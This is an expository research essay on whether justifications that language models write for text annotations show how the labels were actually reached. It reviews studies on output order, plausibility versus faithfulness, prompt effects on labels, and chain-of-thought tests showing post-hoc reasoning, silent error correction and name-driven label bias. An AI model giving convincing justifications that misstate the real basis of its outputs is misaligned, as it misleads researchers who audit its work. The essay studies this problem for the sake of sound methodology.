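# Do the justifications language models write for their annotations show how the labels were reached?

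## What annotation prompts ask for and what a justification would have to show

Annotation, or coding, means assigning each text in a collection a label from a fixed set. A political scientist might sort news reports by the kind of violence they describe, and a sociologist might mark which newspaper passages present a historical figure as an activist. The codebook contains the written definitions of the labels and the rules for when each applies. Trained human coders used to do nearly all of this work, which took time and money. Many researchers now use automated coding, putting the codebook and the texts into prompts for a large language model, which returns the labels.

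Annotation prompts often include a request for a short text that supports the label. This text is the justification, which many papers call a rationale or self-explanation. Researchers read justifications to check the model's work, and some treat them as a record of how the model reached the label. Whether they can be such a record depends partly on whether the model writes the justification before or after the label.

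Suppose, as a running example, that a team is coding posts about politicians as hostile, neutral or supportive. Under its codebook, a post is hostile if it insults or ridicules a politician, and sarcasm counts as ridicule. One post reads: "Great, another speech from the senator. Just what we needed." The model labels it hostile and explains that the author uses sarcasm to mock the senator. Most readers would accept both the label and the justification. But the prompt also contained a line of context with the senator's name, a list of the three options with hostile at the top, and a worked example in which another weary post about a politician was labeled hostile. Any of these could have produced the label, and none of them appears in the justification.

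### Why researchers ask for justifications

A codebook rarely contains everything its authors know. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, treat the codebook as part of the measuring instrument and describe one used to code statements about European Council summits. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original team had evidently settled some boundaries in conversation and never written them down. A model also has only the document, along with whatever associations it picked up in training. Agreement between its labels and the human ones doesn't show that it applied the written rules, since label names or surface cues can lead to the same labels.

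Researchers want to see how a model interpreted the rules, and its justification seems the obvious place to look. In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) used justifications this way to adapt a codebook on how the New York Times portrayed W.E.B. Du Bois. Whenever GPT-4's justifications repeatedly suggested that a phrase was ambiguous, Dunivin rewrote the phrase and tried the passages again. Some misreadings persisted. The code "Academic Repute" was meant to capture Du Bois's standing among academics, but GPT-4 took it to mean his standing as an academic, and only a blunter title, "Out of the Mouth of Academics", helped much. Dunivin also reports that the codes matched human coding better when the prompt asked for a justification, which is a separate reason to ask for one.

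Other prompts ask for justifications for the sake of transparency. Those in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) request them to help users understand the model's reasoning. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, go further and require one with every code, so that a person can inspect grounds for coding that would otherwise remain implicit in the model. Their model creates codes for Danish interviews rather than choosing from a fixed list, but the hope is the same. The worry behind such designs is reasonable because, as Ellegood (2026) points out in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, a chatbot's coding often comes with no clear record of the evidence considered or how the instructions were applied. Ellegood adds that human coding isn't fully transparent either, but it usually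 follows procedures that make the coder accountable.

Justifications can also be useful whether or not they show how the labels were reached. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of coded classroom talk, uses the wording of justifications to predict which labels are wrong, so that people can recheck them.

These purposes require different things from a justification, and researchers don't always distinguish between them. According to *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often request reasoning without clear guidance on its role in the coding process. An audit trail needs an accurate account of how the model got from post to label, but a justification could expose a vague rule or help sort good labels from bad without giving one.

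### What the order of writing allows

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the step to social scientists as a very large logistic regression. From all the text so far the model computes a list of numbers, **h**, and gives each possible next token *t*ᵢ the probability

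P(next token = *t*ᵢ | text so far) = exp(**w**ᵢ·**h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ·**h**),

where **w**ᵢ is a set of weights learned for that token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. What matters for justifications is the phrase "text so far". A token can influence everything after it and nothing before it.

When a prompt asks for a label and then a justification, the model first draws the label *l* from P(*l* | *x*), where *x* is the whole prompt, including the codebook and the post. It then draws the justification *j* from P(*j* | *x*, *l*). The justification cannot have caused the label, because the label was written first. It may still be accurate. If sarcasm in the post led the model to write "hostile", the same sarcasm can lead it to correctly cite sarcasm in the justification. The request for a justification can also change the label, because the request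 is part of the prompt.

With the order reversed, the model draws *j* from P(*j* | *x*) and then *l* from P(*l* | *x*, *j*). The sentence about sarcasm is now part of the input when the model produces the label. It may have determined the label, or the post and the prompt may equally have been enough without it. The sentence can also affect the label and still mislead. If the senator's name led the model to write "mock", and that word then led it to choose "hostile", the justification helped cause the label, but a reader would not learn that the name started it. Finding out how often a label is settled before the first word of the justification takes experiments, because the order of the output doesn't show it.

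Dunivin's prompt shows how little difference there can be between asking for the justification before the label and asking for it after. It tells GPT-4 to "provide a justification of why you did or did not apply the code" and to list the code afterwards. But it supplies one template for cases where the code applies, with a slot for the reasons for applying it, and another for cases where it doesn't. A person filling in either template would have to choose whether the code applies in the opening words. A model might do the same, and most of the justification would then come after the decision, even though the code is listed last.

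Researchers can also end up with an order they didn't choose. Many collect answers through a schema, a list of named fields that the model must fill. In their guide, Fang and colleagues advise having the model reason step by step before giving the final label, yet their example schema puts the score field before the field for the reasoning "to justify the score". Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* states that the output keeps the order of the schema's fields for Gemini 2.5 and later models. *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's documentation to the same effect, but a user there complains that the company's testing page sometimes rearranges the fields when the schema is saved. If that moved the label ahead of the justification, the justification could not have caused the label.

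In a third format, the model has to quote words from the text as evidence. For the running example it might return "Great" and "Just what we needed". Anyone can check that these words occur in the post, which isn't possible with a free-form remark about sarcasm, but their presence doesn't show that they affected the label. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with people and faithfulness separately on classification tasks, including deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In one pair, the first sentence has five children chasing a ball and the second has ten children playing. Human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the words that show the contradiction, while Llama-3-8B returned "children" and "playing". The researchers measured agreement by comparing such word lists, and faithfulness by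 masking the words the model had picked and checking whether its prediction changed. They used the correct label when comparing with people and the model's own label when testing faithfulness. That is sensible, because words offered in support of a label the researcher supplied can't be evidence of how the model chose one.

Like other justifications, quotations that the model writes after the label cannot have caused it. Quotations are also limited to the words of the post, so they could not show that the model chose "hostile" because it was the first option listed.

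The fourth format belongs to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. This hidden text comes before the label and may have influenced it. The visible justification comes after the hidden text, whether it appears before or after the visible label. The order of the visible answer is therefore very weak evidence of what caused the label. Even when the answer gives the reason first and "hostile" last, the model may be copying a label it had already written in the hidden text.

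All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models don't have to, and as the title of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) suggests, the order of their output can differ from the order of their reasoning. Such a model may not have generated the label first, even if the label appears at the top of the answer.

### Faithful and plausible

Research on explaining language-processing systems provides the terms for what a justification would have to show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations can be plausible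 without being faithful, because the training rewards them for looking human, whether or not they match what the model did. They also describe a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to look further.

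Two of their rules for testing faithfulness apply directly to automated coding. A test should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people cannot see whether it is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. A test should not use the correct labels either. A model that codes the senator post as supportive is wrong, but it chose that label on some basis, and a faithful justification would report that basis.

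They support this with a thought experiment. A system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlighting never reflects how the system decided. Being able to spot wrong labels from the wording of justifications is therefore useful, but it isn't evidence that the justifications are faithful.

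The phrase "reasoning process" is hard to define. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model's explanation of its own prediction need not show how the model reached it, since different parts of the input may drive the prediction and the explanation. Most tests of faithfulness edit the input and compare the model's outputs before and after. In their view, such tests measure only whether the outputs are consistent with each other, and this self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

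The objection seems right when applied to claims about a model's inner workings. It matters less for auditing coded data, because an auditor usually wants to know only which features of the post and the prompt caused the model to give one label rather than another. We call those features the basis of the label. A justification is faithful if it represents the basis correctly. An auditor can investigate the basis by changing features and checking whether the label changes, without a theory of how the model works internally. The objection still applies in part, because a justification that passes one such test may still leave out a feature that nobody thought to change.

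Faithfulness in this sense also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will always find cases where a method of explanation is unfaithful, so they propose asking how faithful it is for a given task or kind of input. For example, justifications might usually be faithful for openly insulting posts but rarely for sarcastic ones.

### Four questions about one justification

Reviewers of coded data tend to ask whether a justification is "good", and that can mean at least four things.

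1. Is the label correct? For the senator post this means comparing "hostile" with a careful human reading. The justification can help a reviewer notice an error, but the answer doesn't depend on where the label came from.
2. Is the justification convincing? Readers can settle this by reading. When Jeldtoft and Yousef asked independent experts to assess their model's justifications, the experts rated them highly. That is a good result for plausibility. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule it carries no information about faithfulness.
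3. Does it cite the codebook properly? The codebook has to contain a rule that sarcasm counts as ridicule, and the rule has to fit the post. A reviewer can check both with the two documents side by side.
4. Does it state the basis of the label? No amount of reading settles this one.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The model might label the senator post correctly, give a convincing reason and cite the right rule, yet label every post with this senator's name as hostile. The dataset would then contain a bias that no reader could detect from this justification. The model might also label a sincere compliment hostile because it mistook the compliment for sarcasm, and say so in its justification. That label would be wrong, but the justification would be faithful and would help in repairing the codebook.

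Fang and colleagues show how easily these questions get confused in practice. They had a model score how specific a student's study goal was. With the first prompt, agreement with expert scores on ten conversations was low (alpha = 0.222). In one disagreement, the model scored a goal too high and justified the score by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable". They inferred that the model was counting measurability and actionability, which the rubric treats separately, and that the prompt defined specificity too loosely. After several rounds of revision, alpha rose to 0.894. Their inference may well be right, but the schema placed the score before the reasoning, so the model had probably not yet written those words when it chose the score. The revisions also drew on the general pattern of overscoring. The higher alpha therefore shows that the revised prompt works better, but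 it doesn't show that the justification stated the model's basis for the score.

### Rival bases and what each predicts

Finding the basis for a label requires a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. The candidate bases in the running example lead to different predictions about the result.

| Possible basis | Change to make | Result if this alone is the basis |
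|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Add "I mean it, her last one got the bridge funded" | The label stops being hostile |
| The senator's name | Put another senator's name in the context line | The label changes for at least some names |
| Order of the options | Move hostile from the top of the list to the bottom | The label goes to whichever option is now on top |
| Similar example in the prompt | Remove the example, or relabel it neutral | The label stops being hostile, or turns neutral |

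All of these candidates are plausible. A related task provides direct evidence for names. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models code 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The models coded each statement once without a party name and once with each of four party names, with the wording otherwise unchanged. Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, all long superseded, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. The study measured labels, not justifications, but it shows that a name can be part of the basis for a label. Some annotation prompts deliberately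 include similar examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* (2026) compares prompts that send the same query with different combinations of definitions, label names and the most similar examples.

The added sentence about the bridge removes the sarcasm, but it also adds praise, which might change the label on its own. A second test could keep the sarcasm but change the words, as in "Wonderful, the senator is talking again. I was so hoping for that." If the model based its label on sarcasm, it should still label this version hostile. Labels can also vary from run to run, so one changed label is weak evidence unless the original post gets the same label every time.

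The problem is harder when either of two bases is enough to produce the label. If the sarcasm would produce "hostile" without the name, and the name would produce it without the sarcasm, then changing only one of them leaves the label the same, and both look irrelevant. The label would change only if both were changed together.

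## How asking for a justification changes the labels

Asking for a justification changes the wording of the prompt, which can change the label. If the model writes the justification before the label, the text of the justification can change the label too. Researchers who run a codebook with and without justifications usually measure only the combined effect on accuracy. An increase in accuracy does not show that the model reached its labels for the reasons it gives.

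### The gain in Dunivin's study

Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, the published version of the Du Bois study, compared GPT-4's coding of 111 newspaper passages with labels that human coders had settled by consensus. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the code at random, but as often as it actually did. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. For example, the code "Out of the Mouth of Activists" marks passages in which an activist organization engages with Du Bois's legacy. The human coders applied it to 11 of the 111 passages and GPT-4 to 6, and they agreed on 90% of the 111. A coder who never applied the code would also have agreed with the human coders on 90%. Chance agreement is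 (11/111 × 6/111) + (100/111 × 105/111), or about 0.86, so kappa is only 0.30.

When Dunivin's prompts asked for a justification before the code, GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.6, which Dunivin counts as substantial agreement, on eight of the nine codes. Without the request, it reached 0.6 on six. Asking for justifications raised the mean kappa over all nine codes from 0.59 to 0.68. The gain was larger, from 0.46 to 0.60, when Dunivin put the whole codebook into one prompt instead of giving each code its own prompt. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained less, from 0.29 to 0.34. Agreement between the human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 depending on the code.

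The average gain was 0.09, but it varied widely between codes. The code for Du Bois as an activist rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while the code for passages that list him among other emblematic figures barely changed (0.78 to 0.79) and "Out of the Mouth of Academics" fell from 0.65 to 0.63. Some of the larger gains are based on very few passages. "Coalition Building" rose from 0.44 to 0.60, but the human coders had applied it only nine times, so two or three passages could account for the whole change.

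The gain may also be somewhat overstated, because Dunivin revised the codebook on the same 111 passages and then used them to measure the effect of asking for justifications. The definitions may therefore suit the prompt Dunivin tested them with. Dunivin recognizes this general risk and suggests holding back some passages for a final test. The gain is still real, since it appeared in all three settings, but it won't necessarily be exactly 0.09 elsewhere. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

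### The request without the text

Dunivin's comparison changes two things at once. One prompt asks for a justification and the other doesn't, and in one case the model has a justification in front of it when it produces the code. A third condition, in which the model has to justify its label but gives the label first, would help to separate them. Let *x*₀ be the prompt with no request, *x*₁ the prompt that asks for the label and then a justification, and *x*₂ the prompt that asks for the justification first. The probability of a label *l* is then

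- no request: P(*l* | *x*₀)
- label first: P(*l* | *x*₁)
- justification first: Σⱼ P(*j* | *x*₂) P(*l* | *x*₂, *j*),

where the sum runs over all the justifications *j* that the model might write. Any difference between the first two lines comes from the wording of the prompt. Only in the third line can the text of the justification have an effect.

The best evidence on prompt wording comes from Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. They had three models code social media comments as toxic or not, film reviews on a five-point sentiment scale, tweets by their stance towards a rumor, and headlines about gun violence by how they frame the issue. The prompts varied in whether they defined the labels, whether they asked for a label or numerical scores, whether they asked for an explanation, and whether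 the wording was full or concise. Atreja and colleagues ran every combination and collected 362,928 annotations. Each task had sixteen prompts except sentiment, which had eight because no definitions were available. This design lets a researcher estimate the effect of one feature by averaging over the others.

Asking for an explanation changed the sentiment labels most. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) labeled 19.7% of reviews neutral when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation and 54.4% when it did. Atreja and colleagues describe this as 34% more neutral content, meaning percentage points.

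| Sentiment label | Crowdworkers | ChatGPT, no explanation | ChatGPT, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 18.1% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Somewhat positive | 23.1% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Neutral | 17.6% | 19.7% | 54.4% |
| Somewhat negative | 28.6% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Very negative | 12.6% | 15.9% | 7.9% |

The crowdworkers whose labels served as the standard had called 17.6% of the reviews neutral, so asking for a justification moved ChatGPT's labels further from theirs. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 36%.

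This result is useful because of the order of the output. Three of the four sentiment prompts with an explanation included an instruction to put the response on the first line and the explanation on the second, and the fourth also mentioned the labels before the explanation. If ChatGPT followed that order, it wrote each label before explaining it, so the explanations cannot have caused the shift. The cause would then be the request for an explanation, or possibly the absence of the other prompts' instruction not to provide "any explanation for your output". Atreja and colleagues say the reasons for the shift are unclear. Perhaps a neutral label is easier to defend in a sentence, but their experiment can't confirm that.

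The request had different effects on other tasks. It reduced ChatGPT's accuracy on news frames from 67% to 55%, raised it on rumor stance from 60% to 64%, and left it unchanged on toxicity. Google's PaLM 2 became more accurate on sentiment (50% to 56%) with the same request that lowered ChatGPT's accuracy.

These accuracy figures cover only outputs with a valid label, and asking for an explanation changed how many outputs were valid. PaLM 2 gave valid sentiment labels for 78% of reviews without an explanation and 92% with one, so part of its apparent gain in accuracy may come from scoring a different set of reviews. ChatGPT's sentiment labels don't have this problem, since at least 98% were valid either way.

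### Label first or justification first

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) ran all three conditions on tasks that required the model to support its label with quotations from a document. They used samples of 300 items from five datasets. MultiRC tests reading comprehension, SciFact asks whether a research abstract supports a claim, WikiAttack collects Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks, Evidence Inference asks how two medical treatments compare, and HealthFC checks health claims. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

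| Dataset | GPT-4: no quotations | GPT-4: label first | GPT-4: quotations first | Gemini 1.5 Pro: no quotations | Gemini 1.5 Pro: label first | Gemini 1.5 Pro: quotations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
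| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Accuracy was higher with the label first in seven of the ten comparisons. If justifications helped mainly because the model could use their text, accuracy would be expected to be highest with the quotations first. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the order doesn't matter. That fits the results for Gemini, which showed no significant differences between the orders. It fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 showed significant differences on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, all with higher accuracy when the label came first.

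More surprisingly, asking for quotations after the label went with higher accuracy than not asking for quotations at all in nine out of ten cases, although several of the differences are tiny. The quotations themselves can't explain this, because the model wrote them after the label. The request for quotations might explain it, and so might the worked examples in the prompt. In these conditions, the examples presumably showed quotations along with their labels, which would have given the model a better idea of what counts as evidence.

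Judging by the counts Elbakian and Carton report, accuracy with quotations first covers only the items for which the model returned at least one genuine quotation. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 returned none for 40% of items, so its 88.8% is 159 correct labels out of 179, not out of 300. The two orders may have been scored on partly different documents, so I would not put much weight on a difference of two or three points in the table, but there is no sign of a large benefit from writing the evidence first.

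### Emotion, morality and disagreement

Many codebooks ask for judgments on which reasonable people differ, and it seems doubtful that written reasoning helps with these. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families label the emotions in 100 texts and the moral concerns in another 100. Some prompts gave examples with labels only. Others used chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, and gave examples that included an expert's reasoning. Chain of thought clearly helped the smallest model but did little for the larger ones.

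Chochlakis and colleagues tested whether models learn a labeling task from the examples in the prompt. They scrambled the examples by drawing the texts, labels and reasoning independently, so that a complaint might appear with reasoning about a wedding and the label "fear". A model that learns the task from its examples should then make many mistakes, while one that only recognizes the kind of task and relies on its habits should give much the same labels as before. With proper examples, the larger models gave labels that were closer to their labels under scrambled examples than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues call this the pull of the model's priors, meaning the tendencies it acquired in training.

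This experiment changed the reasoning in the examples and not the reasoning the model wrote about the text it was labeling. It therefore shows that an expert's demonstrations did little to shift the larger models' labels, but the model's own reasoning could still have influenced each label.

The researchers also judged whether the models' reasoning was reasonable, meaning relevant to the text and plausible, even if mistaken. GPT-4o mini's reasoning about emotions was reasonable in 95% of cases with proper examples and in 89% with scrambled ones. On morality the figures were 99% and 81%, though with scrambled examples the labels followed from the reasoning only 48% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning about emotions would have been unlikely to notice that the examples in the prompt were scrambled. Chochlakis and colleagues add that the models routinely missed sarcasm while their reasoning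 was internally valid. In the running example, a model that missed the sarcasm might label the senator post supportive and justify the label coherently by pointing out that the author calls the speech "great".

Reasoning can also affect how well a model predicts disagreement among people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the proportion of annotators who would apply a label, such as hate speech or positive emotion. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models, and ran the chat models with and without chain of thought. The main score was the average gap between the estimated and actual proportions.

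On texts that had divided the annotators, chain of thought brought the chat models closer to the human label proportions in 70% of matched comparisons. The reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18%, and lengthening their reasoning rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model diverged. The reasoning model's output usually focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the chat model's output dealt more with differences among readers.

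More reasoning before the answer therefore doesn't reliably shift labels in one direction. But comparing reasoning models with chat models can't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because the models were also trained differently. Estimating a proportion is also a different task from assigning a label. When Ni and colleagues instead asked for the most likely human label and sampled several answers, the reasoning models predicted the majority label better than the chat models did.

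### Does a gain in accuracy show that justifications are faithful?

Researchers often mention the two supposed benefits of justifications together. Dunivin acknowledges that chain of thought doesn't always explain a model's output reliably, but says it is widely recognized both to improve performance and to give insight into how the model operates. The argument connecting these benefits would be that labels are better with justifications, so the justifications must have helped produce the labels, and therefore must show how the model reached them.

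A justification written after the label cannot have improved that label. Accuracy still rose in most of Elbakian and Carton's comparisons, where the quotations came after the labels. A justification written first, as in Dunivin's study, can improve the label. But that study had no label-first condition, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the justification itself and how much from the request for one.

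The second step fails because writing justifications can improve accuracy even when a justification misdescribes how its label was reached. Suppose that writing justifications leads the model to restate the codebook's sarcasm rule before it labels each post, and accuracy goes up because the model catches sarcastic posts it used to miss. On the senator post, however, the senator's name was already enough to produce "hostile". The justification there still cites sarcasm, in the same words as on the posts where sarcasm made the difference, so it misleads the reader.

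Accuracy is averaged over many labels, so a gain doesn't show whether the justification for a particular label is faithful. If a team gets 70 out of 100 labels right without justifications and 80 with them, at least ten labels must have changed. The other 90 may be the same either way, and the gain doesn't show why the model chose them.

A justification is more likely to show how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without writing something down. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model on 18 tasks, including mathematics, sentiment classification and topic classification, with and without reasoning before the answers. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets. The effect is so large that the model very probably does part of the calculation in the written steps.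 However, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The study trained the model rather than prompting it, so it is only indirect evidence about annotation. But a typical coding task seems closer to the tasks where accuracy fell than to arithmetic. GPT-4 could apply most of Dunivin's codes fairly well without writing a justification.

Even when a model justifies a label with a correct quotation instead of a free-form reason, the quotation may not show how the model reached the label. On WikiAttack, GPT-4's quotations overlapped closely with the human-marked evidence when its label was right (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and hardly at all when it was wrong (0.15). The scoring probably accounts for some of that gap, because the annotators marked evidence only in comments they considered attacks. A model that wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack therefore has no correct words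 to quote. More importantly, Elbakian and Carton state that they are testing whether good evidence goes with correct labels, which they distinguish from whether the evidence reveals the logic of the prediction.

In another experiment, they took the 150 HealthFC documents for which GPT-4 had missed much of the human-marked evidence and deleted that evidence. GPT-4 labeled 97 of them correctly both with the evidence deleted and with it pointed out. These documents evidently contained other passages sufficient to support the right label. A model could therefore quote one sufficient passage and rely on another without changing its accuracy.

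A drop in accuracy does not show that a model's explanations are unfaithful, either. ChatGPT's accuracy on sentiment fell ten points when it was asked to explain its labels, but the explanations could still have accurately described how it reached the worse labels. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct labels to test faithfulness therefore applies to losses in accuracy as well as gains.

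### Labels from a run without justifications

The shift in ChatGPT's sentiment labels creates a problem for audits. Justifications lengthen the output, which costs money, so a team might label 100,000 posts without them and later request justifications for a few hundred as a check. The second run uses a different prompt and produces its own labels, so its justifications explain, at best, those labels rather than the original ones.

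In the results from Atreja and colleagues, neutral was the only sentiment label whose share grew when the prompt asked for an explanation. Each additional neutral label must have replaced another label, so at least about a third of the labels differed between the runs with and without explanations. The true figure could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. An auditor who used the explanations to understand labels produced without them would often be reading an explanation for a different label from the one in the dataset. A shift of this size could also distort any statistics the team computes from the labels.

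Matching labels don't entirely solve the problem, because the request may still have changed the basis for the label. If the model labels the senator post hostile in both runs, for instance, the request may have led it to use a codebook rule that played no part the first time. Supplying the original label and asking the model to defend it doesn't help either.

A team that has already coded its posts can measure how much asking for a justification changes the labels. It can label a sample with and without the request and compare the results, running each prompt twice to see how much the labels vary anyway. If the request makes little difference beyond that variation, the justifications at least apply to the labels the team is analyzing, although they may still misrepresent how the model reached them. If it makes a large difference, the team should request justifications in the run that produces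 the labels it intends to analyze, and check that run's accuracy separately.

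## Whether the label is settled before the justification is written

Even when a model writes its justification before the label, the post and the prompt may already have fixed the label by the time it starts writing, which would make the justification post hoc.

Researchers have two ways to test whether a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning. Some edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others try to predict the answer from the model's internal state before it has written any reasoning. Most of these experiments use exam questions or yes-or-no judgments, and none uses a researcher's codebook. In the task closest to annotation, models judge whether an action is socially acceptable.

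### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the editing tests using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then gave the model none of the chain, its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer without the chain as with all of it, it did not need the chain to reach that answer.

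To compare tasks, they plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning against the share of the reasoning they kept. The area above this curve is close to 0 when the answer is fixed from the start, and grows the later the answer becomes fixed. It was 0.02 for easy school science questions and 0.44 for algebra word problems. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science benchmarks, compared with more than 60% on algebra.

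In another of their tests, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, the correct calculation was 24% of 30%, but the altered sentence made it 20% of 30%. The model carried the error through to 6% and chose 4.67% from the list instead of the correct 7.2%. A model that did not use its reasoning would have given the original answer. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as they did with truncation.

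The tasks where reasoning raised accuracy most didn't always have the answers that depended on it most. A logic benchmark gained only one point of accuracy from chain of thought, but its answers depended on the reasoning more than those of any other task except algebra. A team therefore can't use the accuracy gain from its justifications to judge whether they were written after the label was settled.

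If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and repaired it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases by hand. The researchers altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on mathematics problems and read how each model continued. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and sometimes it corrected silently, reaching the right answer without mentioning any error. When the errors were larger, GPT-4 pointed them out more often and made fewer silent corrections, but silent corrections rose sharply in the other two models. A count of unchanged answers would miss this difference. Truncating the reasoning avoids the problem because it leaves the model no error to correct.

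### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, at every token. Anyone who has the model's files can record them. If the answer is already settled before the model starts to reason, the activations at that point may show which answer it is.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such signs in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

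- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a statement about the order of some objects follows from a description
- whether an action such as "telling on people" is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, which is the last token before the model's own reasoning. They then let the model reason and answer.

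Their method of prediction, called a probe, is simple. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave. For a given layer, let **m**(yes) be the average of the activations for the questions it answered with yes, and **m**(no) the average for the others. The difference

**d** = **m**(yes) − **m**(no)

is a direction that leads from a typical no to a typical yes. For a new question with activations **h**, the score is the cosine of the angle between **h** and **d**:

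s = (**h**·**d**) / (|**h**| |**d**|).

A high probe score predicts that the model will answer yes after it finishes reasoning. Cox and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's own answers, right or wrong, as Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct labels requires. They also shuffled which option was A and which was B so that the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures the probe's success. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered with yes than to a randomly chosen one it answered with no. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models, along with the results of two editing tests on 50 correctly answered questions per model and task.

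| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the social acceptability task, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly before the models wrote any reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the models answer at once, at most one answer in 50 changed. This task resembles simple annotation more than the others, because the model reads a short text and assigns one of two labels based on a social judgment.

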